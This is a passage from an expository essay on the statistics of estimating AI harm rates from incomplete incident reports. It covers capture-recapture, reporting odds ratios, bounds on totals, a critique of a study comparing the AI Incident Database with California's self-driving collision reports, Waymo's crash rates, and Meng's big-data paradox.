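Here t is time, "media" is the worldwide level of Google searches for "deepfake", and a, b₁, b₂ and c are coefficients estimated from the data. The estimate of c was 0.633, so a rise of one standard deviation in searches (about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale) went with 88% more incidents (e^0.633 ≈ 1.88). This estimate is very imprecise, since its standard error is consistent with anything from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many. The researchers then compared each month's count with the equation's prediction and treated any excess as a sign of real risk.

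Correcting report counts for public attention works if attention affects only the reporting of harm, but harm also attracts attention. Suppose deepfake frauds double and the same share of them reaches the database, so the count rises from 50 to 100. Searches for "deepfake" also double because there are more frauds. The raw count correctly shows the increase, but a regression can attribute all of it to the extra searches, which makes the corrected series flat. Now suppose the number of frauds stays the same, but a television documentary doubles both the searches and the share of frauds that people report. The count and the searches change exactly as before, so the regression gives the same result, which is correct only in this second case.

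Abraham and colleagues say the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024 multiplied worldwide attention roughly tenfold. The harm plainly caused the attention in that case, so removing the effect of attention would remove part of the harm. Their prediction also includes the two time terms, so comparing the counts with it removes any smooth acceleration in harm too. Google's attempt to reduce the effect of flu queries during heavy news coverage carried a similar risk, because a bad flu season also increases news coverage.

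To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a case where attention changed for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm. For example, if a film about deepfakes came out in some countries months before others, the researcher could check whether incident reports rose first in those countries. The AIID probably has too few incidents per country for this.

### Estimating unreported harms from two lists

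Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then catching some more. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method, called capture–recapture, also works with two incomplete lists of events:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of events on both. Suppose one list contains 100 harms and another contains 80, including 40 that are also on the first. Half of the second list is on the first, so the first probably contains half of all harms, and the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The two lists together contain 140 different harms, which leaves an estimated 60 that neither recorded.

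Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of harm, and the analyst must match records between them correctly. The hardest condition to meet is independence, which means that a harm's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other.

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared two lists of people killed by American police in 2015. The Guardian compiled one, The Counted, mostly from local news reports, and the other came from official death certificates. The researchers first removed cases that didn't fit the official definition, such as off-duty domestic violence. They then found 599 deaths only in the Guardian's list, 36 only in the official one and 487 in both. The lists therefore contained 1,086 and 523 deaths, and the formula gives 1,086 × 523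 / 487, or about 1,166. A more elaborate model that treated each quarter of the year separately gave the same total. By this estimate, the Guardian had found 93% of the deaths, the death certificates had recorded 45%, and 44 people were on neither list.

This worked fairly well because a coroner fills in a death certificate whether or not a journalist covers the death. But police departments supply information to both coroners and reporters, so a death the police kept quiet might be missing from both lists. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too low. Feldman and colleagues' *Correction* (2017) mentions another study, based on Justice Department data, that allowed for such dependence and estimated about 1,250 deaths a year.

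Two lists compiled from the news would have given a much worse estimate. Feldman and colleagues note that the main news-based databases of police killings contain almost the same cases. Suppose a second newspaper had listed 1,050 deaths, all but ten of which were also on the Guardian's list. The formula would give a total of about 1,096 deaths, fewer than the 1,122 already known from the Guardian and the death certificates.

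AI incident databases have this problem. The AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on much the same news, and Richards and colleagues say that a similar collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also draws mainly on news and trade media. Suppose AI caused 1,000 harms and journalists covered 200 of them. If one database includes 100 of those 200 and another includes 80, chance alone would give an overlap of 40. The formula then gives 200, the number of harms in the news, instead of the 1,000 that occurred. If both databases are also more likely to include the biggest stories, the overlap might be 60, and the estimate would fall to 133.

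Differences between harms can cause the same error even if the databases work separately. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases contain too many cases involving large companies in English-speaking countries. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harms involve such companies, and that each database records 80% of these and 2% of the other 900. Each database then contains 98 harms, about 64 of which are in both, and the formula gives a total of about 149 instead of 1,000.

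An analyst could try to fix this by applying the formula to each group separately. For the large companies, it gives the correct figure of 100. For the rest, each database has 18 harms, and the expected overlap is about a third of one harm. Usually there would be no overlap and the formula would require dividing by zero, so the method tends to fail where correction is most needed.

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate based on AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but don't apply it. Allmendinger and colleagues have already matched records across three databases, so the calculation would be fairly easy, but it would mostly estimate how many incidents reached the news.

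A better second list would come from people who learn about harm in some other way. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points to case reports in medical journals, which he thinks are probably more accurate than the public databases. Doctors often hear about a patient's experience with a chatbot when no reporter does. But there are few case reports, and their overlap with the AIID might be too small to use. Some pairs of lists would also make the estimated total too high rather than too low. For example, if victims who settle privately agree not to talk to journalists, a list of settlements would overlap too little with a list of news stories.

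Even with a correct total, an analyst would still have to divide by exposure to get a rate. Software engineers face the same problem. They have used capture–recapture to estimate how many faults a program contains, first from the overlap in what inspectors found and later from users' reports. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) notes that the number of faults doesn't show how often users run into one, because that depends on how they use the program.

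### Unusual combinations of product and harm

Drug regulators analyze reports with a method called disproportionality analysis, which requires neither the number of patients nor the number of unreported reactions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes it as a search for combinations of drug and reaction that people report more often than one would expect from the rest of the database.

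For AI, an analyst might compare complaints about one chatbot, X, with complaints about all the others. The numbers here are invented.

| | Complaints about self-harm | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 20 | 180 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 4,500 |

For chatbot X there is one self-harm complaint for every nine others. For the rest there is one for every 45. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the reporting odds ratio:

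**(20 / 180) ÷ (100 / 4,500) = 5**

A value of 1 would mean that self-harm was no more prominent among complaints about X than among other complaints. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Analysts commonly flag a combination for investigation when the lower end of the interval is above 1.

Some biases cancel out in the ratio. If X's users complain three times as readily about everything, both numbers in the top row triple and the result is still 5. If people are twice as likely to report self-harm as other problems, whichever chatbot they use, both numbers in the first column double and the ratio still doesn't change. But the effect of publicity about one combination of chatbot and problem doesn't cancel. After a lawsuit that linked X to a suicide, people might become more willing to report self-harm involving X but no more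 willing to report anything else. The ratio would then rise even if X's behaviour hadn't changed.

The result also can't show which chatbot is more dangerous. Suppose X handled a billion conversations and all the other chatbots together handled another billion. X then had 20 self-harm complaints per billion conversations and the others had 100, so X's complaint rate was a fifth of theirs even though its reporting odds ratio was 5. X stands out because people rarely complain about it for other reasons. If its maker halved X's other complaints to 90 by fixing a login fault, the ratio would double to 10. If every chatbot encouraged self-harm equally often and had a similar mix of other complaints, the ratio would be about 1 for all of them, so the analysis would flag none.

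The method needs a large file of reports that name the product and classify the harm consistently. The AIID isn't a good fit because it has fewer than 2,000 incidents for all kinds of AI, many with no known developer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a separate register for failures of AI agents, also notes that the AIID's more detailed classification schemes are optional.

Complaints to a public agency would be more suitable. Mengesha and colleagues report that the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which roughly 4,400, or 6%, mentioned AI. An analyst could compare that share with the shares for romance scams or fake invoices to see where AI is unusually prominent. The complaints would still omit victims who didn't realize a video was fake, and such victims may be more common in some kinds of fraud than others.

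### Putting limits on the total

An analyst who can't estimate the reporting probability may still be able to say roughly how high or low it could be. Dividing the recorded count by the two extremes gives a range for the total:

**count ÷ highest probability ≤ total harms ≤ count ÷ lowest probability**

If a database records 20 harms and between 0.1% and 10% of harms reach it, the total is between 200 and 20,000. For a chatbot with 200 million users, that is between 1 and 100 harms per million users. Allowing for chance variation in a count as small as 20 widens the range for the total to roughly 120 to 31,000.

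Even a range this wide is enough to make a decision if every value in it leads to the same one. Suppose the chatbot replaces an older service that harmed 500 of every million users, according to a reliable survey. The chatbot is then safer even if only 0.1% of harms reach the database. If the older service harmed 20 per million, the range is too wide to show which is safer, but an analyst can calculate the reporting probability at which the two would be equally safe. At 20 per million the chatbot would have harmed 4,000 people, and 20 reports from 4,000 harms is a reporting probability of 0.5%. The chatbot is safer only if the true probability is higher than that. It may be easier to establish whether the probability is above 0.5% than to estimate it exactly.

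Limits can also help with trends, because an analyst may know more about how fast reporting can change than about how complete it is. Suppose the count doubles in a year, and the reporting probability could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 1.5. The number of harms must then have increased, by a factor of between 1.33 and 3. If the probability could have changed by a factor of up to three in either direction, the number of harms might have fallen by as much as a third or risen as much as sixfold.

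The conclusion depends on the limits chosen. Mengesha and colleagues found one possible limit in research that the US Federal Trade Commission has quoted. It suggests that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints about companies. They used this figure to scale up the FBI's count of complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying by about 20 gave estimates of 850,000 victims in 2024, from some 42,000 complaints, and 1.24 million in 2025, from 62,000.

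They rated their confidence in these figures as low. The surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, and nobody knows how many of the complaints involved AI. The 2024 complainants had lost about $138,000 on average. People who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than the typical victim of consumer fraud, in which case 20 is too large a multiplier. But the FBI receives only some of the complaints that the 4.8% covers, which would make 20 too small. Even with an official complaint file and a published reporting rate, the true number of victims could be several times higher or lower.

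Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range of 200 to 20,000 is exactly at that limit. The range for wrongful arrests through facial recognition is much wider. The researchers found only a few documented cases a year, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years. The researchers had no other data to indicate how many searches had led to a wrongful arrest.

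To get narrower ranges, they assign probabilities to the possible trends. The analyst supplies a best estimate and an "uncertainty factor" for both harm and exposure in each period. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true figure lies between half and twice the estimate. Software then draws many random values from these ranges, excludes any harm total below the number of recorded cases, and counts how often the harm rate rises or falls. The resulting percentages look more exact than they are, because the researchers offer no formal way to choose the factors.

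Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a stricter approach, developed by the economist Charles Manski, that makes no guess about the unreported cases. They want to know whether failures cause harm more often when an AI system acts without human approval. Suppose that 60% of the incidents in a database involve such systems and that 90% of all incidents go unreported. If none of the unreported incidents involved such systems, the true share would be 6%. If all of them did, it would be 96%. The true share is certain to lie within this range, but when most harms go unreported, the range is rarely narrow enough to be useful. Srivastava and Sah haven't yet applied the approach to real incidents.

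### What the corrections need from outside the reports

Each of these methods needs either information from outside the reports or an assumption that the analyst can't test using the reports. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) make this argument about capture–recapture in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They treat it as a missing-data problem, in which the analyst wants to count the harms that appear on no list. To estimate that number, the analyst has to assume how the unlisted harms relate to the recorded ones.

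Analysts would usually assume that the lists of 100 and 80 are independent. They could instead assume that the odds of appearing on the second list are five times as high for harms on the first list as for other harms, perhaps because both editors read the same newspapers. The estimated number of harms on neither list would then be five times as large.

| Assumed odds ratio between the lists | Harms on neither list | Total |
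|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 170 |
| 1 (independence) | 60 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 440 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,340 |

All four totals fit the 140 recorded harms perfectly, so an analyst can't use fit to choose among them. More records from the same sources wouldn't help. A third list would let the analyst estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other, but only by assuming something about how all three interact. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that an analyst who can't justify any such assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

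The same reasoning applies to the other corrections. The AIID can't show whether each GitHub star corresponds to more deepfakes this year than last, or whether people searched for "deepfake" because of a crime or a film. Reports also can't show whether publicity made X's users more willing to complain about self-harm in particular, or whether 0.1% is really the lowest plausible reporting probability.

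A company could estimate the reporting probability directly by drawing a random sample of conversations, having reviewers look for harm in them, and calculating the share of those harms that had also reached a database. Random selection would also make the sample independent of the database. But the sample would have to be very large for rare harms. If one conversation in a million causes harm, reviewers would need to check about 20 million conversations to find 20 cases, and if 1% of harms reach the database, probably none of those 20 would be in it.

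## Self-driving cars as a test of corrected counts

For most kinds of AI harm, nobody can check whether a corrected count is right. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them there to report every collision and their mileage. Abraham and colleagues treated the collision reports as the best available approximation of the truth. They then compared them with the 75 self-driving incidents that the AIID recorded between 2014 and early 2025 to see whether the two sources agreed.

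### The AIID against California's collision reports

The researchers compared the two series month by month from January 2019. The AIID had zero to four incidents a month, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had zero to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News stories can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in each direction. The highest of the 13 correlations was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and even that wasn't statistically significant.

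They also sorted every month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic. A month's phase depends on how many standard deviations (SD) its count is from the average of its own series, and on whether counts have been rising over three months. The last column shows how many of the AIID's 128 months fell into each phase.

| Phase | Count compared with average | Recent trend | AIID months |
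|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | No incidents | Any | 73 |
| Rare Mitigated | More than 0.3 SD below | Flat or falling | 0 |
| Rare Occurrence | More than 0.3 SD below | Rising | 0 |
| Endemic Mitigated | Within 0.3 SD | Flat or falling | 26 |
| Rapid Expansion | Any other | Rising | 16 |
| Endemic Unmitigated | At least 0.3 SD above | Flat or falling | 13 |

If AIID incidents tracked the collisions, both series should usually be in the same phase. This happened in 15.3% of months. Some matches occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for them:

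**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated series if each kept its own mix of phases. Here it was 9.7%, so κ was 0.056 ÷ 0.903, or 0.062. κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Finally, the researchers ran an algorithm that divides a series into stretches with different averages. It found five change points in the DMV series and three in the AIID series, but only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. Abraham and colleagues concluded that software working from the AIID alone can't recover the pattern in the collisions.

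### Did the comparison give the AIID a fair chance?

In the phase test, κ makes the agreement between the AIID and the DMV series look worse than it is. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, which put those months in a phase that the researchers never assigned to the DMV series, so at most 39 months could match. Even one AIID incident made a month above average, so the AIID could never be in either of the "Rare" phases, while the DMV series was spread over all five remaining phases, including those two. The two series matched in 13 months, which is still poor agreement, since chance would have produced about eight matches.

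The phase labels are also sensitive to the choice of cut-off. The totals in the table fit a cut-off of 0.5 SD, not the 0.3 SD that the researchers report. In their sensitivity test, a cut-off of 0.3 SD moves all 26 Endemic Mitigated months into Endemic Unmitigated.

The change points are weak evidence either way. Counting from January 2019, they all fall 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 or 70 months into the series, which suggests the algorithm considered only every fifth month. With about 14 dates to choose from, two or more matches would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

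The preprint gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. Its percentages fit 85 months (13 matches is 15.3% of 85), which would extend the series to January 2026. The preprint also mentions 793 collision reports, while the California DMV lists only about 670 for the dates given. The conference version's abstract repeats the κ of 0.062 without any dates. If the AIID data stopped in February 2025 and the software treated the next 11 months as free of incidents, removing those months would raise the agreement to about 18%. Chance agreement would rise too, so κ would barely change.

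A more serious problem is that the two series count different things. The AIID's self-driving incidents come from several states and include Tesla crashes in which a human driver was supervising the car. One of the incidents the researchers rated most serious involved Waze, a navigation app, during a wildfire. The California rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, covers any collision that damages property or injures someone, but only for vehicles operating under a testing permit in that state. Many of these collisions are so minor that journalists have little reason to write about them. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page from the largest American robotaxi company, estimates that in 41% of its federally reported collisions every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph.

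The DMV's list is also incomplete, because the reporting rule covers testing but not commercial service. According to the California State Assembly, companies drove just over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the only company with a permit for commercial deployment, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The DMV lists roughly 140 collisions for 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 in federal records for the whole country. Since more than half of Waymo's driverless miles have been in California, the state's list probably omits most collisions in Waymo's commercial service. As driving moved from testing to commercial service, the list would have included a smaller share of collisions, so the reference series would itself have reporting drift.

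### How well could such a small count do?

Even a perfectly unbiased database would struggle with so few incidents. Suppose the AIID had recorded a random share p of the DMV's collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series would then be about:

**r = √( pV ÷ (pV + (1 − p)M) )**

M is the average number of collisions a month and V is the variance, which measures how much the monthly number fluctuates. In the DMV's list, M is about 9 and V about 25. The AIID had about 8% as many incidents as the DMV had collisions, which gives a correlation of 0.44. For a correlation of 0.9, the AIID would have had to record about 60% of the collisions.

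So no method could have recovered the monthly pattern very accurately from the AIID. But 0.123 is well below 0.44, so small numbers explain only part of the failure. The rest must come from the differences in coverage and journalists' choices about which collisions to write about.

The clearest example of the second cause is the news of Cruise's suspension in October 2023, which raised the AIID count while the company's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Both counts were for the same company in the same state. The rise in the AIID count wasn't statistically significant, but there was certainly no sign in it of the fall in collisions.

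Dividing the AIID's incident count by mileage did not give an accurate collision rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous test miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The DMV lists about 490 collisions for the same months, or about 21 per million miles. As a collision rate, the AIID figure is too low by a factor of 12, even though it includes incidents from outside California.

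The trend is no more certain. The number of AIID incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, which Abraham and colleagues interpret as a sign that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incidents. Over four years this adds up to a fall of about 1.1, which would be large compared with an average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. The data are also compatible with a rise of nearly 0.9 over the same period, so this calculation can't establish that cars became safer per mile, though they may well have.

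### Can experts read what the software missed?

Abraham and colleagues argue that the AIID is still useful for this purpose because someone who knows the industry can work out the phases from the same records. To try to show this, they set aside the Tesla incidents and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect how much the cars drive. On that assumption, they looked through the reports for signs that a company had started or stopped operating.

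The researchers picked out three events. The first was a February 2016 collision between a Waymo car and a bus, which they took as the arrival of self-driving risk in California. The second was a June 2022 Cruise collision that injured several people. In the third, in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company later left the market. They said these events identified two of the most important change points in the DMV series, at either end of its most dangerous period. In the abstract of the conference version, they also credited expert reading with finding boundaries that "the statistics miss".

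The DMV change points match the two Cruise events only loosely. The nearest are December 2021, six months from the first event, and August 2023, two months from the second. The researchers didn't specify in advance how close a date had to be to count as a match. About three quarters of the months between January 2019 and February 2025 lie within six months of one of the five DMV change points, so a month chosen at random would usually have been at least as close to one as June 2022, the date of the first event.

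The experts' reading wasn't blind either. No separate panel took part, and the researchers already knew what had happened to Cruise, whose suspension was one of the events tested elsewhere in the paper. They excluded the companies' own safety reports, but they still knew the history of this well-known industry. A better test would use a less famous technology, give the records to specialists who had not seen the collision data, and fix their dates before the comparison. It would also compare the specialists with people who know nothing about the subject, to find out whether expertise helps.

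The story does not hold up very well where it can be checked against collision records. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) analyses California reports that start in October 2014, 16 months before the Waymo collision that supposedly marked the beginning. The DMV also lists more than 30 Cruise collisions in the second half of 2019 alone. The June 2022 incident may mark the start of Cruise's commercial service, but Cruise cars had already been in collisions in California for years.

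This method also can't show whether the cars became safer, because the researchers assumed that safety per mile didn't get worse and attributed any rise in incidents to more driving. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. Their interpretation could help someone decide when a count has changed its meaning, for example because a large operator has closed, but it doesn't provide the missing harm rate.

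### Deepfakes and the limits of robustness

Abraham and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to deepfakes, for which there is no reference series. After making their three corrections to the 296 deepfake incidents, they searched the remaining "excess risk" for change points. The algorithm found a lasting change in March 2022. In the 43 months of data from then on, risk averaged 0.43 SD above the baseline and never returned to its earlier level.

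To test whether this result depended on their choices, the researchers changed how quickly old deepfake programs lose weight in the exposure index, how much random variation the model allows, how readily the algorithm adds a change point, and how high risk has to be to count as elevated. Deepfake risk was always low at first and high later within the ranges they considered reasonable, so they consider the result reliable enough to inform a diagnosis.

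The date is less stable than the general pattern. With a faster decay in the exposure index, the change came in February 2022, and in one run with the original decay rate, it came in September 2021. When the researchers let the algorithm add change points more readily, the jump to high risk came in January 2023. The raw counts also rose then, from 0.7 incidents a month between October 2021 and December 2022 to 6.7 a month over the next two years.

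The researchers regard the earlier date as an advantage of their method because it puts the rise in risk a year before the rise in the raw count. But there was fewer than one incident a month around March 2022, so a few records could have moved the date. Their explanation for the timing is also doubtful. They link the change to the release of face-swapping programs such as Roop, but elsewhere they describe Roop as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023.

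The statistical model fitted the incidents best when it allowed for fairly little random variation, but the results then had too little structure for the algorithm to detect changes. The researchers therefore chose a setting that fitted less well. They report that the change from low to high risk also appears with the better-fitting setting, so their choice doesn't appear to have created the result, but it illustrates how much the analysis depends on modelling decisions.

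A result that holds under every change of settings may still be wrong, because every version of the analysis uses the same records. If AIID contributors began looking harder for deepfakes after 2021, every version would show a rise even if deepfakes had not become more common. The researchers admit that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from people's greater vigilance in looking for them. They also suspect that the baseline is missing early cases, many of which were confined to underground forums.

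The main conclusions of the self-driving analysis also survived changes to the settings. The algorithm found the major crises no matter how readily it added change points, and it always classified the latest month as Rapid Expansion. Yet the phases barely agreed with the DMV's. Anyone without the DMV data could have mistaken the stability of the results for proof that they were correct.

Conclusions about policy are even more vulnerable. The researchers compared deepfake risk in the three months before and after various laws and company policies. The risk fell by 1.78 SD after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 and rose by 1.77 SD after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019. Both changes were statistically significant, and the researchers cite the first as evidence that early action by platforms works. But the AIID then averaged only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake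 incidents a month, or less than one per three-month period, so a single extra news story could have changed the result.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo's crash count is nearly complete, and its mileage figure covers the same driving. Federal regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo publishes its mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with the company's estimates of human drivers' rates in the same areas.

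| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The missing reports here are mostly for human-driven cars. Regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The human figure of 3.77 includes a correction for this. Without the correction, it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

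This is a corrected report count, like the ones researchers want to produce for AI incidents. It works better because the reporting probability comes from insurance data and a national telephone survey rather than the police reports themselves, and because the result doesn't depend much on the exact probability. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not suit every city. It doesn't correct the human counts for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so if police records miss some of those crashes, the human rates are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than the table shows.

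Early comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers can mislead because the two sides count different things. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, based on California's reports, against about 4.4 for American passenger cars in 2018. The companies had to report even trivial contact, while most human crash statistics include only collisions serious enough for a police report, so the gap doesn't establish that the test cars were several times as dangerous.

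The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using the 1.9 figure would make its cars look about 75% worse than they are.

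Location makes an even bigger difference. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It adjusts these estimates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, because suitable data on human driving don't exist. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they compare Waymo with existing traffic rather than with a careful, sober driver.

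Waymo produced this analysis itself, but it publishes the identification number of every crash report it used so that others can repeat the calculation. Insurance claims offer a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. People choose whether to make a claim, but they have much the same financial reasons to do so whether a person or software was driving the other car. Waymo's lower crash rate has also lasted as the company has expanded. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the latest figure of 82%.

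Mileage is less certain for the industry as a whole, but the crash rate still appears to have fallen. Mengesha and colleagues found that federal reports of crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage grew faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

The 2025 mileage is partly a guess. The researchers extrapolated it from Waymo's announcements and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using 68% alone would reduce the mileage to about 137 million and raise the crash rate to about 7.5 per million miles. Using 49% would lower the rate to about 4.4. Either way, the rate fell from 2024, unless that year's mileage is also badly wrong.

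New rules in California should produce better mileage figures. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules require data on miles travelled, expand the reporting of collisions, and allow self-driving heavy trucks. Reported collisions may therefore rise when companies begin to follow the rules, even if the cars are no more dangerous than before.

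## How far complaining users differ from all users

A company that tests self-driving cars in California must report a collision even if nobody complains about it, but the maker of a chatbot often learns of a problem only because users write in. If 5% of the complaints describe a harm, the share of users harmed is also about 5% only if harmed users are as likely to complain as other users, which is hardly ever true.

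### From a share of complaints to a share of users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and harms one in 1,000. Of the 1,000 harmed users, 5%, or 50, complain to the company. Of the 999,000 others, 0.1%, or 999, complain about something else, such as a failed login. Harmed users account for 50 of the 1,049 complaints, or 4.8%, but are 0.1% of users.

Now suppose a newspaper story about the harm makes harmed users twice as likely to write in. The company gets 100 complaints from them and still 999 from everyone else, so their share of complaints rises to 9.1% even though the chatbot harmed no more people than before. The share would also have been 9.1% if there had been no story and the chatbot had harmed twice as many people. If a price rise had doubled the other complaints instead, the share would have fallen to 2.4%.

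The relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

**odds of harm among complainants = odds of harm among users × (response rate of the harmed ÷ response rate of the others)**

Here the odds of harm among all users are 1 to 999, and harmed users are 50 times as likely to complain as other users, so the odds of harm among complainants are 50 to 999. An analyst who knew the ratio of the two complaint rates could calculate the true share of users harmed. But that ratio depends on the users who didn't complain, and a complaint file contains no information about them.

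*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) compares 38 low-star book reviews that showed signs of suspecting an AI author with 825 that did not. The 38 are 4.4% of the total, but that figure doesn't measure the share of readers who had this suspicion, much less the share of books that AI wrote. Few readers leave a low-star review, and 13 of the 38 reviews were of three books, all about generative AI.

Comparing the reviews with each other is safer. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more about the quality of the content, by 0.9 standard deviations, and less about matters such as shipping. The pattern remained without the books on generative AI, but it is unclear whether AI had made these books worse or readers blame AI when a book is bad.

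### Meng's identity

Suppose a company tries to solve the problem by collecting far more responses. It asks all of its 100 million users whether the chatbot has harmed them, and a million answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error in the resulting estimate.

Let G be 1 for a harmed user and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 for a user who answers and 0 for one who doesn't. The average of G over all users is the true share harmed, and the average of R is f, the share of users who answer. The product RG is 1 only for harmed users who answer, so the share harmed among respondents is the average of RG divided by f. Subtracting the true share gives the error:

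**error = [average(RG) − average(R) × average(G)] ÷ f**

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which is positive if harmed users are more likely to answer. A covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both of their standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). The error is therefore:

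**error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

Here ρ is the correlation between being harmed and answering, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which equals √(p(1 − p)) if p is the true share harmed. The formula holds regardless of why people answer.

In the example, f is 1%, so the middle term is √99, or 9.95. If the chatbot has harmed 0.1% of users, σ is 0.0316. Suppose ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would consider negligible. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.0316, or 0.16 percentage points, larger than the true value of 0.1%. The company would report that the chatbot had harmed 0.26% of its users. In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that harmed users answer about 2.6 times as often as the average user.

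The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem. For a random sample of a million people, it would be about 0.01 percentage points either way, so the company would announce a range of 0.25% to 0.27%. Meng calls this the big data paradox: the more data there are, "the surer we fool ourselves".

Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate:

**effective sample size ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)**

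This comes to about 400 for the million responses. A random sample of 400 is nearly useless for estimating the rate of a harm that affects one user in 1,000, because about two thirds of such samples would contain no harmed users.

If harmed users respond k times as often as the average user, the harm rate among respondents is k times the true rate. Collecting more responses doesn't reduce this bias if k stays the same. The size of k is limited only when a large part of the population responds. If half of all users respond, for instance, harmed users can be at most twice as likely to respond as the average user.

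Complaint files are likely to have a much larger k than surveys. In the first example, harmed users wrote in about 48 times as often as the average user, and ρ was about 0.048. Harmed users' share of complaints was 4.7 percentage points higher than their share of all users. A guess that the chatbot had harmed nobody would have been off by only 0.1 points.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the responses alone, because everyone in the file responded. Meng could estimate it for a survey about the 2016 American presidential election because officials later counted the votes. ρ was about −0.005 for people's willingness to say they supported Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a large survey's estimates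 of Trump's 2024 vote were wrong by more than ten standard errors in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the errors were within the normal range.

The formula assumes that people's answers are correct. If one in 400 unharmed respondents wrongly blamed the chatbot for something, there would be about as many false reports of harm as true ones.

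### Vaccine surveys with 250,000 responses a week

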